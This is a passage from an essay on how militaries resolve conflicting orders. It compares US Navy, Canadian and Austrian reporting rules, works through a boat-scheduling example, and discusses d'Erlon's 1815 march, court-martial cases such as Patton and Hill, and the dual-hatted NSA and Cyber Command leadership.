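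Austria also requires a soldier's second superior to identify himself in some emergencies. If soldiers from different units need unified orders in a critical situation, and nobody has arranged who will give them, the highest-ranking soldier must declare himself their superior. Until the situation ends, he has authority over the soldiers to whom he made the declaration. Any of them who already has an order therefore knows whom to report it to.

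Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has treated creating a conflict between orders as a serious matter. Its *RS Vwgh 1997/6/26 95/09/0265* (1997), a short statement of law, concerns a complainant who interfered with existing orders and so left a soldier with contradictory orders from two superiors. The court considered the soldier's position worrying and held that breaches of the duty of obedience in national defence are in principle not minor. The breach in this case was the complainant's, not the soldier's.

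### The versions side by side

The table lists the five procedures. Three come from the Navy's articles, which give different duties to an officer, an enlisted sailor and the captain of a diverted ship.

| Version | Who must be told first | Form | Who decides | Who reports afterwards | What may stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, officer (article 1024) | The officer who gave the later order | Original order shown, facts in writing | The officer who gave the later order | The recipient, to the first superior; the diverting officer too, if the first superior is above both | The original order, if instructions forbid showing it |
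| US Navy, enlisted sailor (article 1024) | The superior who gave the later order | No set form, but immediately | The superior who gave the later order | As for an officer | No exception in the article |
| US Navy, captain of a diverted ship (article 0907) | The senior officer present | No set form | The senior officer present | The senior officer present, to a common senior; the captain also reports under article 1024 | Whatever the captain's orders do not permit her to disclose |
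| Canada (article 19.02) | The superior who gave the later order | Oral | The superior who gave the later order | Nobody | No exception in the article |
| Austria (§ 7(3)) | The superior who gave the later order, if there is time | No set form | The superior who gave the later order | The recipient and, if he knew of the earlier order, the later superior | No exception in the paragraph |

The officer who gave the first order has no part in the decision in any version of the rule, though he knows best what will happen if his task waits. Some versions don't require anyone to tell him, and the others allow him to be told after the subordinate has switched to the new task. The officer who decides must rely on the subordinate's account of the first task, and the subordinate may know little about why it matters.

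### One boat, two places at 14:00

Suppose a destroyer is at anchor. The north pier and the hospital landing are each fifteen minutes away by boat, in opposite directions. At 13:20 the engineer officer orders Petty Officer Diaz, who runs the ship's boat, to be at the north pier at 14:00 to collect two technicians. At 13:40 the operations officer orders her to be at the hospital landing at 14:00 to collect a crate of medicine. The two officers have equal standing, and their common superior, the captain, is ashore at a meeting. Diaz has to leave by 13:45 to reach either place on time.

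Diaz is enlisted, so the American text requires her to tell the operations officer immediately. She says the engineer officer has ordered her to the north pier at the same time, that two technicians will be waiting, and that the places are half an hour apart. The operations officer may not have known any of this. If he says 14:30 is acceptable, the conflict disappears, and she can collect the technicians and then the medicine.

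But perhaps the medicine has to stay cold, and the truck that brought it leaves at 14:10. The operations officer insists, so Diaz sets off for the hospital landing. She must report to the engineer officer as soon as practicable. With a working radio, that means about 13:46. He then has fourteen minutes to borrow another boat, tell the technicians to wait, or call the operations officer and argue.

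The engineer officer could also order Diaz to turn round. His order would then be the later one, so she would have to tell him that the operations officer had insisted on the medicine. If the engineer officer insisted too, she would have to obey him and report to the operations officer, who might order her back again. Article 1024 sets no limit on this, so in theory the two officers could keep reversing her course indefinitely. In practice, they would have to talk to each other or find the captain.

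Article 1024 does not require the operations officer to report as long as the first order came from an equal. If it had come from the executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, the operations officer would have diverted Diaz from a task assigned by someone senior to them both. He would then have to report to the executive officer at once and show that the public interest required the change.

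If an ensign were in charge of the boat, she would have to show the operations officer her original order and give him the facts in writing. With five minutes, she could perhaps write two lines on a message pad. If the original order was spoken, she would have nothing to show. If she had been told not to reveal it, she could write only that another superior needed the boat at 14:00, and the operations officer would have to choose between the medicine and an unknown task.

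A passenger's presence may change who has to raise the conflict. Under article 1033, the senior line officer in a boat who is eligible for command at sea has authority over everyone aboard and is responsible for the boat's safety and management. This rule does not apply to boats that the Navy has authorised to have their own officer or petty officer in charge. Suppose Diaz's boat is not one of these, and a lieutenant who qualifies is aboard when the operations officer radios. The lieutenant would probably have to raise the conflict, and because he is an officer, he would have to do it in writing.

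Under the Canadian text, the first conversation is almost the same. Diaz tells the operations officer about the conflict, and if he still directs her to the hospital landing, she goes. An officer in charge of the boat would do the same and would not have to write or exhibit anything. But article 19.02 doesn't require anyone to call the engineer officer. If Diaz thinks her job ends with obeying, the engineer officer will find out some time after 14:00, when the technicians call to ask where the boat is.

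Suppose the operations officer's order reaches Diaz as a handwritten note at 13:44, one minute before she must choose where to go, and he has just left the ship by helicopter. An Austrian in her position would go to the hospital landing and report to the engineer officer on the way. Article 1024 and article 19.02 both depend on her being able to reach the operations officer and get an answer. If she can't, her general duty to obey lawful orders requires her to go to both places.

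## Why does the officer who gave the later order decide?

In every version of the reporting rule, the officer who gave the later order decides whether it stands. This is odd, because he wants his own task done and knows about the earlier one mainly from the subordinate who is objecting. The older naval regulations don't explain the choice, but the navies kept this part of the rule for nearly two centuries while changing much of the rest, especially who must be told afterwards that the orders changed.

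### What the navies changed between 1818 and 1990

An early version of the rule is in the Board of Navy Commissioners' *Rules, Regulations, and Instructions for the Naval Service of the United States* (1818), which President James Monroe sent to Congress. If an officer received an order that contradicted the Secretary of the Navy's instructions or another superior's order, he had to point this out in writing to the superior who gave the new order. If that superior still insisted, the officer had to obey and then report to the commander of the ship, the commander of the fleet or squadron, or the Secretary, "as may be proper".

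The officer who gave the first order is not on that list unless he held one of those posts. The report went to people who could reprimand the insisting officer, and it put the subordinate's explanation on record before anyone could accuse him of disobedience. The first officer would not necessarily learn from it that work on his task had stopped. The article also placed no duty on the insisting officer.

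The Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, had a looser version in its *Queen's Regulations and the Admiralty Instructions* (1861). A British officer could point out the conflict orally, and had to do so in writing only if the order did not require immediate obedience. Afterwards he could report through his commanding officer to the commander-in-chief or the Secretary of the Admiralty "if he think it necessary". Canada's article 19.02 appears to descend from this text. Both apply when the subordinate believes the orders conflict, both allow an oral warning, and neither requires a report afterwards.

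By the end of the Civil War, the American rule had moved in favour of the officer who gave the first order. The Navy Department's *Regulations for the Government of the United States Navy* (1865) required the subordinate to report to that officer. An officer who diverted another from a task set by their common superior had to show the department or the officer he was serving under that the public interest required it. If the common superior's order was in writing, the countermanding order had to be too.

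The Confederacy had already printed almost the same three rules in its own *Navy Regulations* (1862), so both sides probably copied an older American text. The Confederate version was less strict, since it required the subordinate to write only "when practicable" and to report to the first officer only "if practicable".

Both Civil War texts also protected secret orders. A captain who met a senior captain had to show him his orders and serve under him temporarily. But under the Navy Department's version, a captain with confidential orders had to say so at once. The senior officer could then delay him only for "an overruling necessity", which had to be explained to the department in detail. The captain had to return to his original instructions as soon as he could.

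The requirement of a good reason dates back to at least 1818, when the Board of Navy Commissioners let a squadron commander change his officers' original appointments only for "good and sufficient reasons", which he had to send to the Secretary immediately. The current article 1051 uses nearly the same phrase for a senior officer present who changes someone's assigned duty.

By 1990 the Navy had extended the rule again, adding a duty to show the original order, an immediate report by the diverting officer and a separate procedure for enlisted sailors. Article 1024 is closer to the Confederate text in requiring the diverting officer to put his order in writing only when possible. It also lacks the 1865 rules on confidential orders and on returning to the first task. In all of these texts, the diverting officer's order prevails if he still insists on it after hearing the objection.

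### The argument for the rule

An officer who gives an order often doesn't know what other orders the recipient already has. When the operations officer told Petty Officer Diaz to collect medicine from the hospital landing, he may have thought her boat was free. Only Diaz was certain to know it wasn't, because the engineer officer had already sent her to fetch two technicians from the north pier, so the duty to speak up falls on her. Nobody yet knew whether the operations officer would still want the boat if the technicians had to wait.

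Once she has told the operations officer about the earlier order, he knows about the medicine first-hand and about the technicians at least in outline. The engineer officer gave his order twenty minutes earlier and may know nothing about the medicine. So if the operations officer repeats his order, she learns that someone who has heard about both tasks thinks the second should come first. He also takes responsibility for the change, because he cannot claim later that nobody warned him.

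Perhaps the best reason for the rule is that the officer who gave the later order is the one Diaz is talking to. The captain is ashore, the engineer officer may be below decks, and she has five minutes before she must leave. Even if someone else could judge better, she might not reach him in time.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that newer information leads to better judgement. The technicians may be coming to repair a pump the ship needs to sail. The engineer officer knows this, but Diaz may know only that two technicians are coming. The operations officer's information about the first task is then recent but incomplete, and he is also partial to his own task. The argument therefore holds only if he is willing to give way when he hears a good reason.

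Suppose, for illustration, that the later task matters more in six conflicts out of ten. The more important task would take priority four times if the first order always stood, and six times if the later order always replaced it without discussion. Now suppose that subordinates warn the officer who gave the later order about the conflict, and that officers withdraw their orders in three of the four cases where the earlier task matters more and in none of the others. The more important task would then take priority nine times.

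If officers never withdraw their orders after the warning, the rule still picks the right order six times in ten. If most later orders are trivial and only two in ten deserve to win, the rule picks the right order twice in ten when officers refuse to withdraw, while letting the first order stand would pick it eight times. The rule therefore works best among officers who interrupt each other for good reasons and heed the warning.

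### Four other ways to decide

One alternative is to let the first order stand, which is close to what the 1865 rule on confidential orders did. Diaz would then fetch the technicians, and the medicine, which has to stay cold, would probably spoil. But the engineer officer could rely on having the boat, and others could rely on the technicians arriving as planned. This alternative does better when a task is one part of a timed plan, or when most interruptions are trivial. However, it rewards officers for booking early. The engineer officer could reserve the boat at breakfast in case he needed it, and nobody could take it from him later in the day.

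Following the higher-ranking officer's order doesn't settle the conflict between these two equals unless their dates of rank break the tie. If the engineer officer received his rank a month earlier, his order to fetch the technicians takes priority for a reason unrelated to the technicians or the medicine. This rule works better when the higher-ranking officer is responsible for both tasks. If the captain had sent Diaz for the technicians, he might have known about the medicine and decided that it could wait. The rule also stops two officers from reversing each other's orders indefinitely. But it works badly when the senior officer is far away and gave his order before anything went wrong.

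Diaz could also choose for herself, which would be fastest. She knows the boat and the water better than either officer. If fog has just closed over the hospital landing, she should probably go to the pier whatever anyone on the ship prefers. Leaving the choice to her works well when only she can see the decisive fact, or when nobody answers the radio. Austria allows a little of this when delay has plainly made the first order obsolete. In other cases, she would be ranking two tasks whose purposes she barely knows, and she might favour the easier trip or the officer whose anger she fears more.

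Finally, she could hold the boat until the captain answered. If he took half an hour, she would miss both 14:00 pickups. Yet the captain would probably make the best decision, because he has authority over both officers and might find a second boat. Waiting is right when delay would do little harm and a mistake would be permanent. For example, if one officer ordered an engineer to blow up a bridge, another ordered him to keep it open, and the enemy was still a day away, the engineer should take an hour to find their common superior.

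Under the reporting rule, somebody decides immediately and others can correct the decision later. This works for the boat, which can turn round, but much less well for the bridge, because the officer who gave the first order would learn of the change after the explosion. The naval articles apply the same procedure to both cases.

### Does the last person to speak always win?

One objection is that the rule rewards whoever calls last. An officer who wants the boat at 14:00 has a reason to wait until 13:44, when Diaz can still hear his order but nobody else has time to intervene. If all the officers learned this, they would hold back their orders until the last minute, which would be worse for everybody.

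Under the American rules, the officer who diverts a boat must justify the diversion, and the first officer will hear about it. The officer who gives the later order therefore gets the boat for a few minutes, but the engineer officer can still dispute the decision or call the captain once he has Diaz's report. If an operations officer regularly took boats for trivial errands, the captain would soon tire of hearing about it.

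However, the operations officer has no duty to justify his order, because the first order came from his equal. The reply to the objection therefore rests on Diaz's report alone, and she makes that report after she has changed course. If the engineer officer has no other boat, he learns from the report whom to blame but still does not get his technicians.

Canada's article and the Admiralty's rule of 1861 don't require a report, so they leave even fewer safeguards. The insisting officer has at least heard the objection, and the subordinate can testify that he did. An officer who expects an awkward conversation may also hesitate to insist, since the first officer will eventually notice that nobody has done the job. But by then the first officer will have lost the time in which he could have made other arrangements.

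A further weakness of a voluntary report is that the subordinate must decide whether to complain about a superior who has just overruled him and may influence his next promotion. He is most likely to keep quiet about an overbearing officer, whose diversions most need reporting. If the report is compulsory, nobody can accuse him of telling tales. The British report also went to the commander-in-chief or the Admiralty, so a captain who lost the use of a boat might never receive a message about it. The last-speaker objection largely succeeds against rules of this kind.

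### D'Erlon's corps, 16 June 1815

On 16 June 1815, two days before Waterloo, the French army fought two battles in Belgium, about ten kilometres apart. Napoleon attacked the Prussians at Ligny. Marshal Michel Ney, who commanded the army's left wing, attacked part of the Duke of Wellington's army at the crossroads of Quatre Bras. I Corps, under Jean-Baptiste Drouet, Count d'Erlon, had about 20,000 men, roughly a sixth of the army, and 46 guns. It spent the afternoon marching between the two battles, and most of its men fought in neither.

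D'Erlon gave his account in a letter to Ney's son in 1829. Ney had ordered him around midday to bring the corps up to Quatre Bras, and he rode ahead of his column. Near the village of Frasnes, one of Napoleon's aides, General Charles de La Bédoyère, showed him a pencilled note for Ney that directed the corps to Ligny. La Bédoyère had already turned the column. D'Erlon went to join it and sent his chief of staff, General Delcambre, to tell Ney. Ney was hard pressed and counting on the corps, so he sent Delcambre back with a firm order for it to return.

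Witnesses' times differ by an hour or more, but the column probably turned at about 16:30 and came into view of Ligny at about 17:30. It appeared from an unexpected direction, and French troops took it for the enemy. Napoleon held back the final attack by his Guard until an officer had identified the column. Ney's recall reached d'Erlon at around 18:00. D'Erlon left an infantry division and some cavalry near the Prussian flank, where they did little, and marched the rest back, arriving at about 21:00, when the fighting was over. Ney had failed to take the crossroads. The Prussians had lost at Ligny but got away, and they reached Waterloo in time to help defeat Napoleon.

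Historians still dispute who issued the order that turned the column. Later accounts name at least three officers as the messenger. No one has found the pencilled note, and the restored royal government had shot both La Bédoyère and Ney by the end of the year. At 15:15 Marshal Soult, Napoleon's chief of staff, had sent Ney an order to attack the Prussian flank and rear. One theory is that a messenger carrying a copy of this order met d'Erlon's column and turned it on his own initiative. Another is that Napoleon wrote to d'Erlon directly. In his memoirs from St Helena, Napoleon found the movement hard to explain.

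The best evidence is probably a letter that Soult sent Ney on 17 June. He wrote that the emperor had ordered d'Erlon to move on Saint-Amand, a village on the Ligny battlefield, and that the Prussian army would have been destroyed if d'Erlon had done so. Soult's job was to send out the emperor's orders, and he wrote the letter the day after the battle. The letter makes it likely that Napoleon wanted the corps, but it doesn't establish whether he meant to bypass Ney.

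If article 1024 had bound the French, d'Erlon would have had to tell Napoleon, who gave the later order, that Ney was expecting him. La Bédoyère could vouch for the note, but he could not know whether Napoleon would still insist after hearing how many of Wellington's troops were reaching Quatre Bras. Napoleon was perhaps an hour's ride away, so asking him and getting an answer would have taken about two hours, while both battles went on. The rule depends on the later officer reconsidering once he has heard the objection, and an officer who has sent his order by messenger is not there to do so. In effect, d'Erlon did what the Austrian regulation prescribes for urgent cases by obeying the new order and sending word to the first superior.

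His report then produced another conflict, because Ney recalled the corps knowing where it was going. Article 1024 would have required d'Erlon to obey this later order, as he did. His reasoning was close to the argument for the rule, since he took an informed officer's insistence as evidence. He wrote in 1829 that he had to assume the need was urgent, because Ney was recalling him in spite of the emperor's note. He therefore turned away from a battle he had almost reached and towards one he could not reach before dark.

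Ney complained in a letter ten days later that Napoleon had taken the corps without telling him. Article 1024 would have required d'Erlon to report Ney's recall order to Napoleon, who could have reversed it with about two hours of daylight left.

Simpler rules would probably have worked better that day. Under a rule that the first order stands, the corps would have been in action at Quatre Bras by early evening. If the higher-ranking officer's order had prevailed, it would have attacked the Prussian flank at Ligny. Even letting d'Erlon choose at 18:00 might have worked, since he could see that one battle was close and the other was hours away. Waiting for the common superior would not have helped, because that was Napoleon, and the best evidence suggests he had already given his order.

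Napoleon could have answered part of d'Erlon's question in advance by writing in the note whether the order still applied if Ney had already committed himself to a battle. Article 1024 does not require an officer who sends an order by messenger to include such a statement.

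## Can a subordinate be punished for obeying one order and not the other?

When Petty Officer Diaz takes her boat to the hospital landing, she leaves two technicians on the north pier and fails to carry out the engineer officer's order. Failing to obey a lawful order is a crime in the US forces. Even so, American military courts have protected people who obeyed one order at the expense of another, though they gave much less help to a sailor who obeyed neither.

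### What a prosecutor has to prove

Article 90 is the more serious charge. Under the current (2024) Manual for Courts-Martial, reprinted by The Orders Project, the prosecution must prove that Diaz received a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer, knew he was her superior, and willfully disobeyed him. "Willfully" means in intentional defiance of authority, so forgetting an order is not enough. Article 92 does not require defiance for ordinary orders. The prosecution need only prove that a member of the armed forces issued a lawful order, that Diaz knew about it and had a duty to obey it, and that she failed to do so.

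| Charge | What the accused must have known or intended | Longest confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying a superior commissioned officer (Article 90) | Knew of the order and the officer's status, and meant to defy him | 5 years, or death in time of war |
| Violating a general order or regulation (Article 92(1)) | Need not have known of it | 2 years |
| Failing to obey another lawful order (Article 92(2)) | Knew of the order | 6 months |
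| Dereliction of duty (Article 92(3)) | Knew of the duty, or reasonably should have | 3 months for neglect, 6 months if willful, longer if someone dies or suffers serious injury |

An order requires immediate compliance unless it expressly or implicitly allows delay. Under the Manual, disobeying an order that requires immediate compliance means declaring an intention not to obey and making no move to comply. Diaz's telling the operations officer that another officer has already claimed the boat is not a refusal, so pausing to raise the conflict is not in itself disobedience. Diaz also commits no offence merely by telling the engineer officer at 13:46 that she won't be at the pier at 14:00. When an order concerns the future, saying that one will disobey it is not yet disobedience, although carrying out the intention may be.

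### Orders that contradict a higher order

Disobeying an order is an offense only if the order is lawful. The 2024 Manual keeps the older rule that a general order contrary to "lawful superior orders" is not lawful. The Army's Criminal Law Deskbook, a text for military lawyers that The Orders Project excerpts, states more broadly that orders must not conflict with those of a higher headquarters or reduce their effect. In *United States v. Green* (1986), for example, an Army court refused to enforce a Fort Stewart rule against having any alcohol in one's system on duty, because the rule detracted from an Army-wide regulation.

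This is hard to reconcile with article 1024, under which a commander can divert a lieutenant from an admiral's task and she must obey if he insists. If every order contrary to a higher officer's order were unlawful, she could ignore the commander, and the article would lose much of its purpose. The best explanation is probably that the Manual's sentence concerns general orders, while article 1024 deals with a particular order to a particular person. The Secretary of the Navy, who is above the admiral, also issued the article, so a commander who follows it is using authority that the Secretary has allowed him. The Deskbook's broader wording doesn't draw this distinction, so the lieutenant's lawyer might still argue that the commander's order was unlawful.

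A lieutenant who refused an order because she thought it conflicted with a higher one would take a considerable risk. In *United States v. Walker*, the Army's appeals court ruled that a soldier's orders to deploy to Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War violated an Army regulation. In 1995, the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the highest US military court, held that this ruling was wrong. A lieutenant could likewise be wrong about whether an order conflicts with a higher one.

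### Patton and Hill

The Army Court of Military Review gave the clearest statement on choosing between orders in *United States v. Patton* (1969). The U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review quoted its central sentence in *United States v. Hill* (1988): there can be no prosecution for "a subordinate's election to obey one of two conflicting orders" when obeying both at once is impossible. Under this rule, Diaz can't be prosecuted for choosing one order over the other, because no boat can be at both the pier and the hospital landing at 14:00.

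Hill's own case was less sympathetic. He was a seaman recruit who worked as a mess cook on the destroyer *Benjamin Stoddert*. At 06:30 on 15 June 1987 he had to report to the enlisted dining facility and, because he was under restriction, also attend a muster for restricted men in a different part of the ship. He was in bed at that time and went to neither.

The Navy charged him under Article 86 with failing to go to his place of duty, and under Article 92 with disobeying the commanding officer's order to attend the muster. He pleaded guilty to both. On appeal he argued that the trial judge should not have accepted the pleas without first deciding which of the two places he was supposed to be in.

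The court rejected this argument. It saw no true conflict of the kind in *Patton*, because an order enforcing the commanding officer's orders took precedence over routine work. Hill should have gone to the muster, which the judges presumed would take a few minutes, and then to the galley. He would then have had a defence for arriving late. The court added that the muster order may have been the later of the two, although the record was unclear, and that by military custom a later lawful order overrides an earlier one that it contradicts.

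The judges also pointed out that Hill could have avoided the problem by speaking up. His restriction order required him to tell the chief or duty master-at-arms (the ship's police) beforehand if he could not make a muster for any reason. They might have excused him, and if they had refused, he would have known where to go.

The court upheld both convictions, holding that a sailor gets the defence by complying with the order that takes precedence, and that Hill violated both of his responsibilities by staying in bed. The result is odd, because if the muster took precedence at 06:30, Hill had no duty to be in the galley then and should arguably have been guilty only of missing the muster. The judges did agree that the convictions should count as one for sentencing, because they arose from the same act.

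*Hill* is useful but limited authority. Hill pleaded guilty, so no defence was tested at trial, and the remarks about notice and later orders were not essential to the result. A prosecutor today would probably also have to charge the missed muster as a different offence. According to the Deskbook, the court in *United States v. Hargrove* (1999) held that failing to report for restriction must be charged as failure to go to an appointed place of duty, not as disobedience of an order.

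*Patton* and *Hill* could lead to different results if Diaz defied the operations officer and went to the pier. She would have obeyed one of two incompatible orders, which seems to be all that *Patton* requires. But a naval court could reply that once the operations officer had insisted, article 1024 settled which order she had to follow, so *Patton* no longer protected her choice. I think that is the better argument, because *Patton* makes most sense where the subordinate has no rule for choosing.

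### When the command makes obedience impossible

A second order sometimes makes it impossible to obey the first. In *United States v. Clausen* (1971), decided by the United States Court of Military Appeals, the accused, a Navy officer back from a year in Vietnam, had orders to report for duty at Yokosuka, Japan, on 12 June 1969. He had a seat on a flight from California on 10 June but did not take it. At 16:20 that day, a little over two hours after he should have reported for the flight, he went to a naval headquarters in Seattle and said he wanted to leave the Navy as a conscientious objector.

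The headquarters told Clausen to come back the next morning ready to start work there, and he did. The Navy then prosecuted him for failing to obey his transfer order to Japan. He pleaded guilty, and the trial judge sentenced him to dismissal and a loss of pay. The Court of Military Appeals threw out the conviction because, although Clausen had missed the flight, he was not yet overdue in Japan when he received a countermanding order, and he had obeyed it.

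Clausen won even though he had done a good deal to create his own predicament. The judges treated it as enough that he had received the Seattle headquarters' new order in time and obeyed it. They did not discuss whether that headquarters had the power to cancel a transfer ordered by the Bureau of Naval Personnel in Washington. This helps Diaz, who would otherwise have to work out which of two officers had the stronger claim to her boat.

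The court compared Clausen with a soldier named Williams, who in July 1967 refused to prepare for a flight to Vietnam. His company commander ordered him to report to a building by 13:00 to finish his paperwork. When he didn't, a guard took him to the stockade, and he was still there when the flight left that evening. The Army convicted him both of disobeying the order to report and of deliberately missing the flight. In 1968 the Court of Military Appeals reversed the conviction for missing the flight but let the one for disobedience stand, because Williams had been free to walk to the building until 13:00.

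Lawyers sometimes read *Williams* too broadly. The Deskbook cites it as authority that a person arrested before an order falls due has a defence. But in the passage quoted in *Clausen*, the *Williams* court expressly left open how far the Army could punish a man for missing a duty when his own offence had led to his arrest. *Clausen* is the stronger authority for someone with conflicting orders, because the second order in that case sent the accused to work rather than into confinement.

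A later order cannot excuse an offence that is already complete. In *United States v. Cooper* (1982), an example in the Deskbook, a soldier disobeyed an order to go upstairs and change his clothes. He was then ordered to go to the orderly room, but this did not excuse his earlier disobedience. Similarly, if Diaz had refused the engineer officer at 13:20, the call about the medicine twenty minutes later would not excuse her refusal.

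Whether a subordinate can be punished also depends on whether the later order replaces the earlier one or adds to it. In *United States v. Rios* (1972), a lieutenant told a soldier to go inside and hand his unauthorised name tag to the first sergeant or the executive officer. When the soldier asked why he couldn't just give it to the lieutenant, the lieutenant replied, "Fine, take it off and give it to me." The United States Court of Military Appeals held that this reply had revoked the first instruction, so the soldier could not be guilty of violating it. He had apparently violated the second one, but nobody had charged him with that.

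In *Rios*, a single officer changed his mind, so it was easy to find that he had revoked his first order. An officer who diverts someone else's subordinate often doesn't make clear whether the earlier order still stands. If the operations officer tells Diaz to collect the medicine "first", she is still responsible for the technicians and could be punished for leaving that job undone. If he tells her to collect it "instead", she can at least argue that she is no longer responsible for them. She would do well to ask which he means before she casts off.

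### The defence of obedience to orders

Diaz could also rely on Rule 916(d), which protects people who obey an order unless they know it is unlawful or it is obviously unlawful. The defence applies to any offence, so it could cover her absence from the pier, since the operations officer had sent her elsewhere.

According to the discussion printed under the rule, obeying a lawful order justifies what the subordinate did, whereas obeying an unlawful one can only excuse it. This discussion is official guidance, but as supplementary material it does not have the force of law under the preamble to the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Manual for Courts-Martial United States (2023 Edition)* (2023). The distinction still helps Diaz, because she has a defence even if the operations officer had less authority over the boat than they both thought.

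Diaz loses the defence if she knew that the order she obeyed was unlawful. Suppose the captain has ordered in writing that only he may send the boat to the hospital landing, and Diaz has a copy. Her warning to the operations officer would then prove that she knew about the restriction. It would not prove that she knew his order was unlawful, because she could reasonably think that article 1024 required her to obey once he insisted. Still, a prosecutor would have a much stronger case than if she had known only about two technicians. She should ask the operations officer whether the captain has agreed.

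### What the warning is worth in court

None of these American decisions requires a warning for the defence to succeed. In *Patton* the test was whether anyone could have complied with both orders, and in *Clausen* the officer won because he had obeyed the countermanding order. The reporting rule still helps Diaz because it makes clear which order she must follow. After the operations officer has heard her and insisted, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she still had a duty to be at the pier at 14:00, and without that duty she committed no offence under Article 92(2).

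The warning is also good evidence for the sailor, because the prosecution must prove under Article 90 that she defied authority. Someone who reports a conflict to one officer, obeys him and promptly tells the other does not look defiant. Her message also proves that she knew about the engineer officer's order, but he could probably have proved that anyway.

Suppose instead that she tells no one and goes to the hospital landing. She might still invoke *Patton*. The prosecutor would answer that the operations officer would have accepted 14:30, so she could have done both jobs if she had spoken up. *Hill* gives this answer some support, because the judges blamed the conflict there partly on a failure to give notice. But Hill had obeyed neither order, and his restriction order expressly required him to speak up. It is much less certain how a court would treat a sailor who stayed silent but obeyed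 one of her orders.

Silence may also be an offence in itself. Dereliction under Article 92(3) covers duties that a regulation imposes, and article 1024 imposes a duty to warn. A prosecutor could perhaps use Article 92(1) instead, because the Manual's sample charge for violating a general regulation has a blank for an article of Navy Regulations. That charge would not require proof that Diaz knew of article 1024. Regulations that only offer general guidance may not be enforceable under Article 92(1), but article 1024 gives individuals specific instructions. The same reasoning would apply to a diverting officer who fails to make his own report to the common superior.

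In practice a prosecutor will usually have a simpler charge available than failure to give notice. Hill's restriction order required him to give notice, but the Navy charged him with missing the muster and the galley instead.

Canada makes the duty to warn more explicit. Article 19.01 of its Queen's Regulations requires every member to learn and obey the regulations, so a member can hardly claim not to know about the oral warning required by article 19.02. The regulations also require him to obey the later order if the officer insists, so they are unlikely to support a charge of abandoning the earlier one.

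In British law, the subordinate's state of mind matters more than it does under Article 92. According to the official commentary on the UK's *Armed Forces Act 2006* (2006), disobeying a lawful command is an offence only if done intentionally or recklessly. Negligence is not enough, although negligently failing in a duty is a separate offence. It would be hard to describe a British sailor in Diaz's position as reckless if he had warned the operations officer and called the engineer officer. He might be reckless if he knew about both orders, told nobody and hoped that the technicians would find another boat.

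## What changes when one commander holds two posts?

Petty Officer Diaz's conflicting orders came from two officers. Suppose the ship is short of officers and one lieutenant does both jobs. He knows about the technicians and the medicine, decides the medicine matters more, and gives Diaz a single order, so she has no conflict to report. But the technicians still wait on the pier, and their own boss may never learn that the lieutenant weighed their time against the medicine.

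This lieutenant is a small-scale example of a dual-hatted commander, an officer who holds two command posts at once. In larger cases, each post often has its own superior. The commander can then settle a conflict between the two organisations before anyone below him receives an order, but he may receive conflicting orders himself.

### Why armed forces combine posts

Defence officials consider it fairly common for one commander to hold two posts, according to *Defense Cybersecurity* (2017), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The head of US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, also leads the joint US-Canadian air defence command. The Air Force and Navy commanders who support US European Command also support US Africa Command. If both commands request the same tanker aircraft for the same day, one Air Force general receives both requests.

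Armed forces usually combine posts when two organisations share something scarce, such as aircraft, specialists or intelligence. If each organisation had its own head, a dispute might have to go up to a cabinet minister. A dual-hatted commander, who heads both, is a common superior at a much lower level and is easier to reach quickly.

The commander still has only one working day to lead two organisations, and his superiors may each expect their own task to come first. The arrangement also hides some decisions, because one head can change his mind without leaving a record unless he chooses to, where two who disagreed would tend to write memos and argue in front of somebody senior.

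### Cyber Command and the National Security Agency

In the best-documented American case, one person leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect sensitive government systems. Cyber Command, a military command, defends the Pentagon's networks and attacks enemy networks. The Secretary of Defense ordered the creation of Cyber Command in 2009, and in 2010 the president put the NSA's director in charge of it so that it could use the agency's tools and infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the new command also borrowed NSA staff and equipment. Lisbeth Perez of the news site MeriTalk notes that the shared leadership was supposed to be temporary. Sixteen years later, Army general Joshua Rudd holds both posts.

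Rudd answers to the Secretary of Defense both as commander of Cyber Command and as director of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. But the NSA serves the whole government, and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's spy agencies, also has a say in what it collects. The Secretary can settle a purely military dispute, but if the Secretary and the intelligence director disagree, only the president has authority over both.

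### Reading a server or shutting it down

Suppose the NSA has broken into a server that a foreign gang uses to plan attacks on hospitals. Analysts read the gang's messages every day and warn some of the targets. Cyber Command learns that the gang will strike on Friday and wants to use the same access to wipe the server.

If the server is left running, as the analysts want, they will keep collecting intelligence, but Friday's attack may go ahead. If Cyber Command wipes the server, that may well prevent the attack, but the gang will realise that somebody got in and move to another server, which the analysts may need months to find.

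Rudd can ask both teams what they would lose. Perhaps the analysts have nearly found a second way in and need two more days. Perhaps the cyber team can wait until Thursday night, or disable only the program that the gang needs on Friday. If neither is possible, he has to decide whether stopping one attack is worth losing warnings of later ones. He may decide badly, but he will know what each team stands to lose.

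In *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?* (2017), Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, concluded that Cyber Command would usually win these disputes if the government appointed separate heads without agreeing on a new way to settle them. The NSA can keep listening without preventing a later attack on the server, but an attack usually ends the listening. The NSA's director would have to notice a planned attack in time and persuade somebody above Cyber Command to stop it.

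The reporting rule would help by forcing Cyber Command to hear the NSA's objection before acting, but it would not correct this imbalance. Someone has to get into a server before anyone can wipe it from inside, so the order to collect intelligence will usually come before the order to disrupt. A rule that lets the later order prevail would therefore favour disruption in most cases, and nobody could restore the access afterwards.

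Chesney also considered who else might decide. Cyber Command would probably distrust a decision by the Director of National Intelligence, and the NSA would probably distrust one by the Secretary of Defense. A committee with equal numbers from each side could tie, so it would need an outsider such as the president's national security adviser. He thought a decent system was possible, but that the government should design it before any split.

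A shared commander helps only with disputes between the two organisations he leads. In 2008, according to a later Washington Post investigation, military computer specialists dismantled a website that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to watch extremists. The military believed that fighters were using the site to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq. The CIA objected because it would lose the intelligence. The operation also accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. Even a general leading both the NSA and Cyber Command could not have settled that dispute on his own authority, because he would not have run the CIA.

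### Should the two posts have separate holders?

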